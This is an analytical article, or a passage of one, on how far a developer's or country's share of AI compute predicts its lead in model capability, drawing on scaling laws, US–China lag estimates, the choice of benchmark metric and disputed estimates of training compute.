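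A new method can give larger efficiency gains to developers with more compute if its error falls faster as compute increases. Suppose that, above some minimum, the old method's error falls in proportion to C^(−p) and the new method's to C^(−q), where C is compute and q is larger than p. Setting the two errors equal shows that switching divides the compute needed by a factor that grows as C^(1 − p/q), where C is now the compute used by the old method. If p is three quarters of q, a developer with 10,000 times as much compute gets ten times as large an efficiency gain from the same published method.

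A small developer may therefore have benefited little from algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for a tiny training run of 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of new algorithms may have brought only a twentyfold gain, less than hardware would have gained under Moore's law.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version of the idea, in which capability equals min(A, C) × C, where A is the level of the algorithms and C is the developer's compute. Better algorithms help a developer only until A reaches C. When A is 15, the earlier actors with 60 and 15 units of compute have capabilities of 900 and 225, a ratio of four to one. When A rises to 60, the larger actor's capability rises to 3,600 and the smaller one's stays at 225. The ratio is then 16 to one, even though both actors have the same algorithms and neither has added compute.

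If real progress is anything like this, compute share understates the advantage of the compute-rich, whereas critics usually complain that it overstates it. But a country whose chips are scattered across projects would miss much of that advantage, because the advantage depends on the compute behind a single model.

Small developers may also have trouble finding such methods. In Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, techniques meant for large models made small ones worse, so a researcher with few chips could easily test a technique that would help a large model and discard it.

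Gundlach and colleagues' figures for 2023 call for caution because they are extrapolated very far from models with at most 29 million weights. The team acknowledges that better tuning might have improved the LSTMs, and its study leaves out the newer methods that train models to reason. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also raises the possibility that researchers found algorithms that suit large budgets because budgets were growing, and might have found different ones if compute had stayed scarce. Some improvements do work at every scale. Sanderson and colleagues combined several and got up to a 3.5-fold gain in small models, and conclude that restricting chips can slow a country's progress but not stop it.

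### When there is no exchange rate

If gains depend on scale, A also depends on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that all use the same efficient design. The models' efficiency appears to grow by 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. Both calculations are correct, so a yearly rate means little without knowing the reference method.

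A fundamentally different way of building AI could make effective compute impossible to calculate. Hernandez and Brown defined it as the raw compute the old methods would have needed to match the new models, and there may be no such amount. If the old method could never score more than 80 percent on some test, however much compute it used, and the new one scored 85 percent with a single unit, no multiple of the old method's compute would be enough. An actor with the only copy of the new method would have, on paper, 100 percent of the world's effective compute for that test, even if it owned almost no chips. On an easier test that both methods can pass, the old method might need only five times as much compute as the new one.

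A finite ratio can be just as unhelpful. Suppose that each doubling of compute under the new paradigm helps as much as a thousandfold increase did under the old one. Two actors using the new method, with 60 and 15 units of compute, are two doublings apart. Matching the first actor with the old method would take a million times as much compute as matching the second. Hernandez and Brown foresaw numbers like this and recommended comparing whole curves of performance against compute instead of reducing them to one figure.

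The move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was a less extreme change. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that it was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though it raised running costs. Even a true paradigm change would upset the ranking by compute only while some actors lacked the new method. Once the actor with 60 units learned it too, the actor with 15 would be behind again.

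## How large a capability lead does a larger share of compute buy?

If two developers use equally good methods and one has ten times as much compute, its model should be better. Scaling laws give a rough idea of how much better. Most of them have the form

L = A × C^(−α) + L₀

where L is the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen before. C is the number of operations in training. L₀ is loss that no amount of compute can remove, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers estimate A, α and L₀ by training models of many sizes.

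*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses 1,070 for A, 0.155 for α and 1.7 for L₀, based on the "Chinchilla" scaling law that DeepMind researchers published in 2022. With these numbers, a training run of 10²⁴ operations gives a loss of 1.90, which is 0.20 above the minimum. Ten times as much compute reduces the excess to 0.14, and another tenfold increase reduces it to 0.10. Each tenfold increase removes 30 percent of the remaining excess, so each one lowers the loss by less than the one before.

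According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), bigger training runs still produce better models, but a growing part of the improvement comes from work developers do after the initial training.

Loss is hard to relate to commercial or military usefulness. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) connects it to test scores. Suppose an answer is N tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. When mistakes are rare, the error rate is about N times the excess loss, so both fall by 30 percent with each tenfold increase in compute. Halving the error rate takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute, or about 90 times.

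If capability means how many times the error rate has halved, then capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. The Rosetta Stone scale shows the same pattern in actual benchmark scores, where M = k × ln(C) + b. For two developers whose methods are equally good, b cancels out and the difference in capability is

M₁ − M₂ = k × ln(C₁ / C₂)

The capability lead depends only on the ratio of the two developers' compute. With the average k of 0.168 that Ho and colleagues found, a tenfold advantage gives a lead of 0.39 points, a little over a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, whether the developers use 10²⁴ and 10²³ operations or 10²⁸ and 10²⁷. A hundredfold advantage gives a lead of 0.77 points, only twice as large.

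### From a compute ratio to a lead in months

People usually describe leads in AI in months. To convert a compute ratio into months, let R be the leader's compute divided by the follower's, and let g be the factor by which each one's effective compute grows in a year. The follower reaches the leader's present level once its own effective compute has grown by a factor of R. If that takes T years, then

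g^T = R, so T = ln(R) / ln(g)

Suppose that each year both developers increase their compute fivefold and their methods become three times as efficient. Then g is 5 × 3 = 15. A compute ratio of 4 gives a lead of about 6 months, a ratio of 10 gives about 10 months, and a ratio of 99 gives about 20 months.

Gundlach and colleagues take the fivefold growth rate from the history of deep learning between 2010 and 2022. The threefold rate is close to the 2024 estimate of algorithmic progress. Both figures are uncertain, so the table also gives the lead for slower and faster growth. Eightfold growth could come from threefold growth in compute and 2.7-fold growth in efficiency, and thirtyfold growth could come from fivefold growth in compute and sixfold growth in efficiency.

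| Share of compute against one rival | Compute ratio | Lead if g = 8 | Lead if g = 15 | Lead if g = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 months | 6 months | 5 months |
| 90% | 9 | 13 months | 10 months | 8 months |
| 91% | 10 | 13 months | 10 months | 8 months |
| 99% | 99 | 27 months | 20 months | 16 months |
| 99.9% | 999 | 40 months | 31 months | 24 months |

The first column shows why a share is a poor guide to the size of a lead. At fifteenfold growth, going from 50 to 90 percent of the compute adds about 10 months to the lead. Going from 90 to 99 percent adds nearly 11 more, though the share rises by only nine points, and going from 99 to 99.9 percent adds another 10. An analyst who treats 90 percent and 99 percent as roughly equal dominance will miss about half of the lead at 99 percent. For a share s against a single rival, the formula becomes T = ln(s / (1 − s)) / ln(g), so the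 lead changes slowly with share near 50 percent and very quickly near 100 percent.

A small advantage in compute produces only a short lead. At fifteenfold annual growth, a developer with twice a rival's compute is about three months further ahead than it would be with equal compute. OpenAI had about 1.5 times Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025, which would put it less than two months ahead if the two companies were otherwise alike. Developers release models every few weeks to several months, so a lead that short could easily disappear and return with each release. Compute share may be good enough to separate the United States from China, but not to determine which leading American developer has the best model.

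The formula also explains how a country can be years ahead in chips but only months ahead in models. Parrack describes the American lead as multiyear in compute and a few months in research. World AI compute has been growing about 2.6-fold a year, and at that rate a country needs 2.3 years to increase its chips ninefold. Closing a ninefold gap in effective compute takes much less time, because better methods also raise effective compute and because developers have increased the size of their training runs faster than the world's stock of chips has grown.

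A ten-month lead can mean a larger capability gap in one period than in another, depending on how fast models are improving. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in time taken by a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. In 2025, METR estimated that time horizons on software tasks were doubling every seven months, so a ten-month lead meant tasks 2.7 times as long. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), an analysis by an independent commentator, puts the recent doubling time at about four months. At that rate, the same lead would mean tasks 5.7 times as long. Faster progress shortens a lead in months, but it doesn't necessarily shrink the difference between the models.

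### How far behind are Chinese models?

If the United States has seven to ten times China's compute, the formula with fifteenfold growth gives a lead of nine to ten months. Evaluators observe a slightly shorter lead. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. In Freedom Frequency, Dan Wang estimated the lead at six to nine months.

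CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and judged it to be about eight months behind American models. CAISI's method resembles that of the Rosetta Stone scale, but it compares models task by task. It estimates each model's ability from its results in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and then finds when American models reached the same level. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 should solve a task about 93 percent of the time if DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving it.

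DeepSeek reported a shorter lag. On the benchmarks it chose, its model was about as good as American models that were two months old. I trust CAISI's longer estimate more because CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance and some of them were private, which makes it harder for a developer to train for the test. However, CAISI belongs to one of the two governments in the race.

Other evaluators have found shorter lags. NDTV reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, scaling01 placed Kimi K3 4.4 to 5.3 months behind after the Chinese start-up Moonshot released the model in July 2026.

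These lags are backward-looking. They measure how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability. A forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present ability. The two are equal if both sides improve at the same rate. If the leader's effective compute grows fifteenfold a year and the follower's only eightfold, a tenfold lead gives a backward-looking lag of 10 months and a forward-looking lag of 13. scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview about 11 months after its release, roughly twice Kimi K3's backward-looking lag. The forward-looking lag is harder to estimate, but it matters more for power because it measures how long the leader is the only one with a capability.

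The predicted lag of nine or ten months roughly agrees with the observed lag of six to nine. This is weak evidence that compute explains the lead, partly because the growth rate is so uncertain that the formula could have agreed with almost any plausible lag. A tenfold compute ratio gives a lag of 8 to 13 months in the table, but less than five months if methods improve sixtyfold a year. If growth is fifteenfold a year, the lags of 4 to 14 months that Epoch AI observed correspond to compute ratios from 2.5 to 24.

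Chinese developers have also copied by distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Wang says this has helped them stay close. Anthropic has reported tracing distillation attempts to Chinese companies, but scaling01 notes that nobody outside those companies knows how much the attempts helped. If copying has saved Chinese developers several months, their lag would have been longer than the observed one with compute and methods alone. Parrack warns that distillation, stolen weights or copied algorithms could remove most or all of the American lead overnight.

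Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind. If the lag grows, it will be hard to separate the effects of the two measures, because the United States is tightening both at once.

National compute also differs from the compute in one training run. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) points out that export controls affect a country's whole AI ecosystem more than individual training runs. A developer with fewer chips can put a larger share of them into its best model. MiniMax, for example, put about 2.4 times as large a share of its R&D compute spending into final training runs as OpenAI did. If an American developer had ten times as much R&D compute as a Chinese one, and they divided it as OpenAI and MiniMax did, the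 American developer's final training runs would use only 4.2 times as much compute, and its predicted lead would fall from ten months to a little over six. That is within the observed range, but the prediction from national totals was also in or near that range.

A better test would compare many developers and check whether those with more compute are ahead by about as many months as the formula predicts. In one case, scaling01 found Google behind the best Chinese models in July 2026 on the Artificial Analysis Index, a combined score weighted heavily toward coding and agents. Google DeepMind had been using more than ten times the compute of an average top-five Chinese developer at the end of 2025, so by the formula it should have been most of a year ahead.

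### The case that models converge

The formula above assumes a constant compute ratio. Gundlach and colleagues consider a more extreme case, in which one developer keeps increasing its budget and another never does. They conclude that the second developer's models, which they call "meek", will still nearly catch up.

Both developers start with $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ operations. The meek developer spends the same amount on every new model. Its effective compute still grows 3.9-fold a year, because each year a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation and better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as effective. The other developer gets the same gains and also multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year, so its raw compute grows fivefold and its effective compute 14-fold.

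The difference in loss between the two is

ΔL = A × C₀^(−α) × (3.9^(−αt) − 14^(−αt))

where C₀ is the compute they start with and t is the number of years. At first the second term shrinks faster, and the gap opens. Later the second term has almost nothing left to lose, and the gap closes as the first term shrinks. With the Chinchilla numbers, the gap peaks at 0.20 after a little over three years. It falls to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty.

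By the tenth year, the richer developer uses about 340,000 times as much compute as the meek developer, or 99.9997 percent of their combined total. Judged by compute share, the meek developer would look irrelevant, even though its model predicts text almost as well as its rival's.

Gundlach and colleagues also estimate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell, with 95 percent confidence, which of two models predicts text better. The observer would need about 2.65/ΔL tokens, where ΔL is the gap in loss between the models. That is 13 tokens when the gap is largest and about 220 after twenty years, which is still less than a page. A human reader would need far more, so the models might seem identical to most people long before they were equal.

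The same team found that people who only run models catch up faster than those who train them. If running costs fall by a factor of ten, a user with a fixed budget can run a model ten times as large, which developers following the Chinchilla law would train with about 100 times as much compute. By 2025, the gap in benchmark scores between the best models and those costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had narrowed sharply. But when Gundlach and colleagues used model size as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap between large and small models seemed to be constant or growing.

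Many actors can get most of the frontier's ability without training a model, as long as they have enough chips to run the best open-weight ones. Epoch AI found that these models have been an average of four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. That gap is not trivial, because it was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Gundlach and colleagues predict that the meek developer's loss converges with the leader's, even as its lag in time grows without limit. After ten years, the meek developer has the loss that the leader had 4.8 years earlier, and after twenty years it is 9.6 years behind. The losses still converge because, by then, the leader's last several years of work have barely changed its loss. Whether the meek developer has caught up depends on whether those last small improvements in loss are worth anything.

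Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that small differences in average loss might be important. Few tokens in ordinary text involve arithmetic, so learning arithmetic hardly changes a model's average loss, but it matters a great deal to people who need calculations done. Gundlach and colleagues' argument also assumes that models learn from a fixed body of human text. Developers now train models on synthetic data and by reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success, and those methods may not run into the same limit. Gundlach and colleagues also thought that the side with more compute might keep extending its lead in competitive settings, where each side looks for situations that the other handles badly.

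### Why the choice of metric decides the answer

*Two AI Metrics Diverged*, whose team includes all three authors of the earlier paper, turns that caveat into a general result. Fogelson and colleagues consider any measure of performance P(C) that is smooth and never falls as compute rises. They call the measure meek if

P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀) → 0 as t → ∞

for every pair of growth rates b > a > 1. In other words, a developer whose effective compute grows more slowly must end up with practically the same score as one whose compute grows faster. They call every other measure "mighty".

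On any measure with an upper limit, the gap between two developers eventually shrinks toward zero, because both scores keep rising toward the same ceiling. This applies to every benchmark scored from 0 to 100 percent, however difficult the questions are.

A measure without an upper limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, provided that its slope against log log C eventually moves in only one direction. The logarithm of compute after t years is t × ln(b) + ln(C₀) for the faster developer and t × ln(a) + ln(C₀) for the slower one, so the gap in log C keeps growing. The gap in log log C is the logarithm of the ratio of those two expressions, and it settles at ln(ln(b)/ln(a)), or about 0.66 for the two developers in *Meek Models*. For any such measure that grows more slowly than log log C, the gap shrinks to zero. Log log C grows so slowly that very few measures without an upper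 limit would be meek.

Capability on the Rosetta Stone scale is proportional to the logarithm of compute. If Gundlach and colleagues' two developers used the same methods, the capability gap between them would grow by about 0.21 points a year. After ten years, the gap would be twice the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, even though their losses were converging.

This result assumes that the ratio between the rivals' compute grows every year. If the ratio instead stays at ten to one, the gap stays constant on a measure proportional to log C and shrinks toward zero on any measure that grows more slowly, such as log log C. A stable share of compute therefore gives a smaller long-run lead than a rising one.

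Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the choice of metric with two software engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the code at regular intervals and wants as little of it as possible to be wrong. This engineer measures the share of code that is correct, which cannot exceed 100 percent. The other wants to hand over the longest task that the model can complete with a tolerable risk of failure, and so measures task length, which has no upper limit.

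Suppose a task consists of many steps, all of which must succeed. A model that fails at 2 percent of steps has an even chance of completing 34 in a row, and a model that fails at 1 percent has an even chance of completing 69. By the Chinchilla scaling law, the second model needs about 90 times as much compute as the first. Now suppose both error rates fall tenfold, to 0.2 and 0.1 percent. An engineer who needs only single steps done sees success rates of 99.8 and 99.9 percent and buys whichever model is cheaper. But an engineer who delegates long tasks can, at the same even odds, hand over 693 steps to the better model instead of 346 to the other, so the difference between the models has grown from 35 steps to 347.

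The figure of 90 is an estimate for errors in predicting text, and it probably overstates what longer tasks require. With effective compute growing fifteenfold a year, the Chinchilla law would make the length of feasible tasks grow about 1.5-fold a year, whereas METR's seven-month doubling time amounts to 3.3-fold. Developers have evidently made models more reliable on long tasks in ways that do not much improve their prediction of text. If this improvement continues to depend on compute, a compute advantage helps the second engineer considerably more than the scaling law implies.

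Fogelson and colleagues apply the same idea to METR's trend by comparing a frontier developer with one whose budget stopped growing when GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Their figures imply that at the start of 2030 the frontier model would succeed at 99 percent of one-hour tasks and the other model at 86 percent. Five years later both would succeed at 99 percent or more. Over those five years, however, the frontier model's time horizon would grow from about 320 hours to 120,000, some sixty years of full-time work, while the other model's would grow from 8 hours to about 220. They describe these as stylized estimates, not forecasts, and it is hard to know what a sixty-year task would be. Still, the example shows that the same trend can support a prediction of convergence or of runaway concentration, depending on whether capability is measured by success on one-hour tasks or by time horizon.

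Reports comparing the United States and China often use measures with a maximum score. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence, which found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year and by 6 percent in June. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent in October. These gaps tend to shrink as both sides approach the maximum. A model that scores 94 out of 100 is only 3 points behind one that scores 97, but it makes twice as many mistakes.

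Kimi K3's lag also depends heavily on the choice of index. It was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has no upper limit, but only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Index, which stops at 100. To check whether this ceiling explained the rapid Chinese progress on the second index, scaling01 stretched out the scores near the top. Chinese developers still had the fastest bursts of progress, so either at least some of the catching up was real or they had trained for the kinds of tasks that the index tests.

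### Reaching a threshold or winning a contest

Power involves both kinds of measure. For some capabilities, such as automating a phishing campaign or guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, Fogelson and colleagues point out that most of the harm may be possible once a model is good enough. A government that can already disable an enemy's electricity grid may deter that enemy about as well as one that can do so more elegantly. For such capabilities, a compute ratio of nine to one gives the side with more compute a head start of perhaps ten months.

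Ten months could still be decisive if the leader can use them to gain a lasting advantage, such as a market it can keep or a weapon that destroys a rival's defenses. Gundlach and colleagues call the period in which a few developers are far ahead a "governance window" and note that small groups could use it to accumulate power. But whether they succeed depends on what the capability does and how quickly they can use it, neither of which can be inferred from the number of chips.

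Other kinds of power depend on beating someone who is also improving. Chess has examples of both kinds. Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so more compute doesn't help a chess program win against people, though it may still help it beat another program.

A standard model of two-player games, which Fogelson and colleagues use, gives each player a strength and takes its chance of winning to be that strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. Studies of the board games Hex, Connect Four and Pentago found that a program's strength rises as a power of its training compute.

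If strength were proportional to compute, a player's chance of winning would equal its share of compute. An actor with 90 percent of the compute would win 90 percent of the time, however good both sides became. This is the best theoretical case for compute share as a measure of power, but it depends on the exponent relating strength to compute. If strength rises only with the square root of compute, a 90 percent share wins 75 percent of contests. If it rises as slowly as error rates fall under the Chinchilla law, the same share wins only 58 percent. With an exponent of 2, it would win 99 percent. Researchers have estimated the exponent for a few board games, but the exponents for markets and wars are unknown. Even in games the advantage can disappear, because extra compute adds little once both players are close to perfect play.

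Cybersecurity can involve both a threshold and a contest. Many attackers will eventually reach the threshold of being able to find and exploit a known kind of flaw. But there is no obvious limit to how many targets they can attack at once, or to how well they can adapt when a defender responds. Two countries might therefore be equally able to break into an unprotected network, even though one would reliably defeat the other in a sustained conflict.

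In winner-take-all competitions, such as automated trading or a government contract for the best model, a developer can keep winning even as its lead shrinks toward zero. Compute share is useful here only if it correctly identifies the leading developer. It may do so when one competitor has ten times as much compute as another, but a 50 percent advantage gives a lead of less than two months, which the rival's next release could erase.

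## Do leading developers owe their lead to compute or to unpublished techniques?

A compute ratio predicts a lead only if everyone's methods are equally good. If the leaders have better methods that they keep to themselves, a rival could buy as many chips and still be behind. Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson of MIT, who wrote *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much such methods matter and concluded that progress at the frontier comes mostly from compute. Ten months later, Anthropic published a statement that suggests otherwise.

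### How to separate compute from technique

The MIT team collected data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Each model had a score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. To estimate training compute, the team multiplied the number of weights by the number of tokens in the training text, and then by six. It then fitted the equation

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(C) + δ + ν + ε

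where y is the model's score as a fraction, corrected for guessing, and C is its training compute. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. The term δ depends only on the period in which the model came out, ν depends only on who made it, and ε is whatever remains for that one model. The team's estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times as much compute multiplies the odds by 2.2. That would take a model from a score of 50 percent to 69 percent.

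The value of β comes from comparing larger and smaller models made by the same developer in the same period. If newer models from all developers do better than their compute predicts, the improvement goes into δ, the shared progress. If one developer's models consistently do better than other developers' models of the same size and age, the difference goes into ν, the "secret sauce".

Dividing δ or ν by β converts it into compute, so a developer's methods have the same effect as multiplying its compute by 10^(ν/β). Shared progress let a model from late 2024 do as well as one from early 2023 with 7.5 times the compute. This is equivalent to multiplying compute by roughly 3.5 a year, well within the range of other estimates.

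Only lasting advantages count as secret sauce in this design. If OpenAI discovers a method and its competitors learn it within a few months, most of the gain counts as shared progress. Better algorithms raise ν, but so do better data, better engineers and a larger "teacher" model to learn from.

### How 88 percent, 14 percent and a factor of 61 fit together

The study's main results measure different things, though they sound contradictory. Compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier, and company effects explain only 14 to 18 percent of the differences among models, yet some developers are up to 61 times as compute-efficient as others.

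The 14 to 18 percent figure describes variation in scores across the whole collection, and most of those models are far from the frontier. Compute explains 32 percent of that variation, and 45 percent among the 122 models from major developers. Compute, date and developer together leave nearly half of the variation in the full collection unexplained. Even after allowing for all three, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency gets 41 times as much from its compute as one at the 10th, so developers apparently have trouble repeating their own successes.

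The 80 to 90 percent comes from just two models, the best of the earliest period and the best of the latest. Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 30 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 85 percent with about 5,000 times as much compute, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. By the team's accounting, compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the change of company 0.3, while GPT-4.5's inefficiency by OpenAI's own standards subtracted 1.3. Compute's 2.9 can therefore account for the entire improvement. But this finding describes how the frontier moved over two years, and it doesn't explain why one developer is ahead of another at a given moment, when the top few have similar amounts of compute.

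The factor of 61 compares Nvidia and Microsoft with small, little-known developers. Among the major developers, the largest difference is about 27-fold. Even a factor of 61 adds only 1.4 to the logarithm of the odds, half of what a 5,000-fold increase in compute adds. Compute can therefore be the main driver even if some developers have a large efficiency advantage, as long as compute varies more than efficiency does.

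The table gives the team's estimates for well-known developers. The ranges are rough 95 percent intervals based on its standard errors for ν.

| Developer | Efficiency relative to small developers | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61 | 41–92 |
| Microsoft | 60 | 37–99 |
| xAI | 13 | 0.2–950 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 0.2–550 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 0.2–380 |
| Google | 6 | 2–19 |
| Meta | 5 | 1–23 |
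| DeepSeek | 2 | 0.6–8 |

There is strong evidence that Nvidia and Microsoft have unpublished techniques that give them an advantage. For OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the study's ranges are so wide that they provide almost no evidence about whether these companies' methods are better than other developers'.

Unpublished techniques matter most clearly in making small models perform well. In January 2023, the smallest model from a major developer to score 15 percent on the exam took about 10²³ operations to train. By the end of the period, Nvidia had reached the same score with one-fiftieth as many operations. Companies' own techniques and shared progress contributed about equally to the reduction.

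### What Anthropic disclosed

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the company's account on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He was responding to OpenAI's proposal to limit AI development according to how well models predict text, a measure he considers inadequate by itself. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Kaplan wrote that algorithms have improved so quickly in recent years that they have been the main source of growth in capabilities. He thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in a training run.

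Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that people have typically overestimated the compute behind Claude. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* that this count includes reinforcement learning.

If this is true, compute can't explain most of the recent improvement in those models. GPT-4 took roughly 10²⁵ operations to train, so a Claude model that took 10²⁶ used at most about ten times as much compute. A tenfold increase adds 0.39 points on average on the Rosetta Stone scale. GPT-5 was already 1.05 points above GPT-4 in 2025, and the best models of 2026 are better still. So at most about a third of the gain could have come from a larger training run, and the rest must have come from better methods and data.

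California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define frontier models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has been asking lawmakers to lower it to 10²⁵, which gives the company an interest in showing that leading models fall below the current threshold. However, Anthropic was correcting outsiders' figures long before it began asking for this change. Willison (2025), a blog on software and AI, recorded that Anthropic had told a writer that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

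"Most" also allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the sizes of closed models, replied to backslashN that the largest ones, Fable and Mythos, may well have taken more than 10²⁶ operations. Fable 5.2 has the highest published score of any Claude model.

### What wrong compute estimates do to a regression

Nesov had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, based partly on their price and Anthropic's likely profit margin. After the disclosure, Nesov instead guessed that the model was about 30 percent smaller and trained on half as many tokens per weight. Since a smaller model also gets fewer tokens in total, these changes cut the estimate to about a quarter.

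How such an error changes the MIT regression depends on which models it affects. If analysts had overestimated every model's compute by the same factor, no comparison would change. If they had overestimated only one company's compute, by a constant factor, β would still be the same, but that company's ν would absorb the whole error. Anthropic's efficiency in the table is about 9. If its models really took a quarter of the compute that the team assumed, the correct figure is about 35, which moves Anthropic from slightly below xAI to well above it.

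Random errors instead weaken the measured relationship between compute and scores, which lowers β. Converting an advantage into compute means dividing by β, so a low β exaggerates the efficiency factors and makes compute look less important than it is.

This may explain an odd result in the MIT team's appendix. Among the 61 largest models from major developers, β is only 0.47, and shared progress contributes a factor of about 51 instead of 7.5. Methods may have improved more for large models, since some only help at scale, or the compute figures for large models may be inaccurate enough to have lowered β. With the lower β, compute accounts for 1.7 points of the 2.5-point rise between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, which is most of the rise but no longer all of it.

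Only 16 of the 809 models have compute figures that depend on a website's estimates for closed models. These are too few to change β much in the full sample, but they include the models at the frontier. The team assumed that training GPT-4.5 took 4 × 10²⁷ operations, eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest training run of known size. If GPT-4.5 took no more than Grok 4, compute's contribution would fall from 2.9 to 2.2 and GPT-4.5 would look much less inefficient, but compute would still account for most of the improvement.

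Because these estimates were doubtful, the team repeated its analysis without them. The best remaining model was DeepSeek-V3. Compute still appeared to be the main source of progress, contributing 1.5 to the log-odds.

But the figure for DeepSeek-V3 appears to be wrong too. The team credits it with 10^25.8 operations. DeepSeek reported 2.8 million chip-hours, which at 35 percent of an H100's peak speed comes to about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, or one-eighteenth of the team's figure. The team probably counted all 671 billion of the model's weights for every token, which would give its figure. But DeepSeek-V3 is a "mixture of experts", a design in which each token passes through only a small part of the network, so only 37 billion weights are active at a time.

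With the lower figure, DeepSeek-V3 had about four times the compute of Llama 2 70B, not 80 times. At the same β, compute contributes about 0.5 of a total improvement of 1.8, or a little over a quarter. This check was supposed to show that the result doesn't depend on guesses about closed models. Once corrected, it seems to show that methods mattered more than compute.

Regressions on estimated compute can also be circular. An analyst who infers from a model's impressive performance that its training run was enormous has assumed that capability comes from compute, and a regression on such estimates will then confirm that assumption.

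The two accounts also cover different periods. The MIT data end in March 2025 and leave out ten reasoning models, because the team could not measure how much compute those models use when answering. With them included, progress at the frontier appeared to depend less on scale, though compute remained the largest factor. Kaplan's figures are for 2026, after developers had spent another year or more on reinforcement learning. Compute may have been the main driver until early 2025 and methods since then, but the doubts about GPT-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 make even the claim about the earlier period uncertain.

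### What data would settle it

Developers already have most of the necessary numbers. For each model, they would need to publish how many operations they used in pretraining and in reinforcement learning, and how much compute went into synthetic data and teacher models. Outsiders could then test all the models the same way and rerun the regression without guessing the compute figures.

A developer could get even better evidence by training one model with its 2023 methods and budget, one with its 2026 methods and budget, and two more with the methods and budgets swapped. Comparing the four would show how much of the improvement came from compute, how much from methods, and how much from methods that only work with a large budget. Training a model with 2023 methods on a 2026 budget would waste a lot of money, so a developer would probably run this experiment at smaller scales and extrapolate.

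In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) guesses that companies already measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and asks them to publish the data. They would also have to state the size of the runs, because a technique's benefit can depend on scale. In Davidson's invented example, mixture of experts gives a 1.1-fold gain at 10²⁰ operations and a 4-fold gain at 10²⁵.

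OpenAI has disclosed too little to settle the question. In November, it published prediction errors for 13 of its models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that these errors had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the three years before. Larger training runs, better methods or better data could have caused the acceleration. Separating these explanations requires knowing how much compute each model used, which OpenAI did not publish.

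Developers have a good reason not to publish more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because it "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes that its competitors could gain from its knowledge as well as from its chips.

### Techniques that compute pays for

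Kaplan's argument is about the compute in a single training run. He also wrote that compute is perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. His position is therefore a much weaker objection to using compute share as a proxy for power than it first seems.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how this works:

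software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

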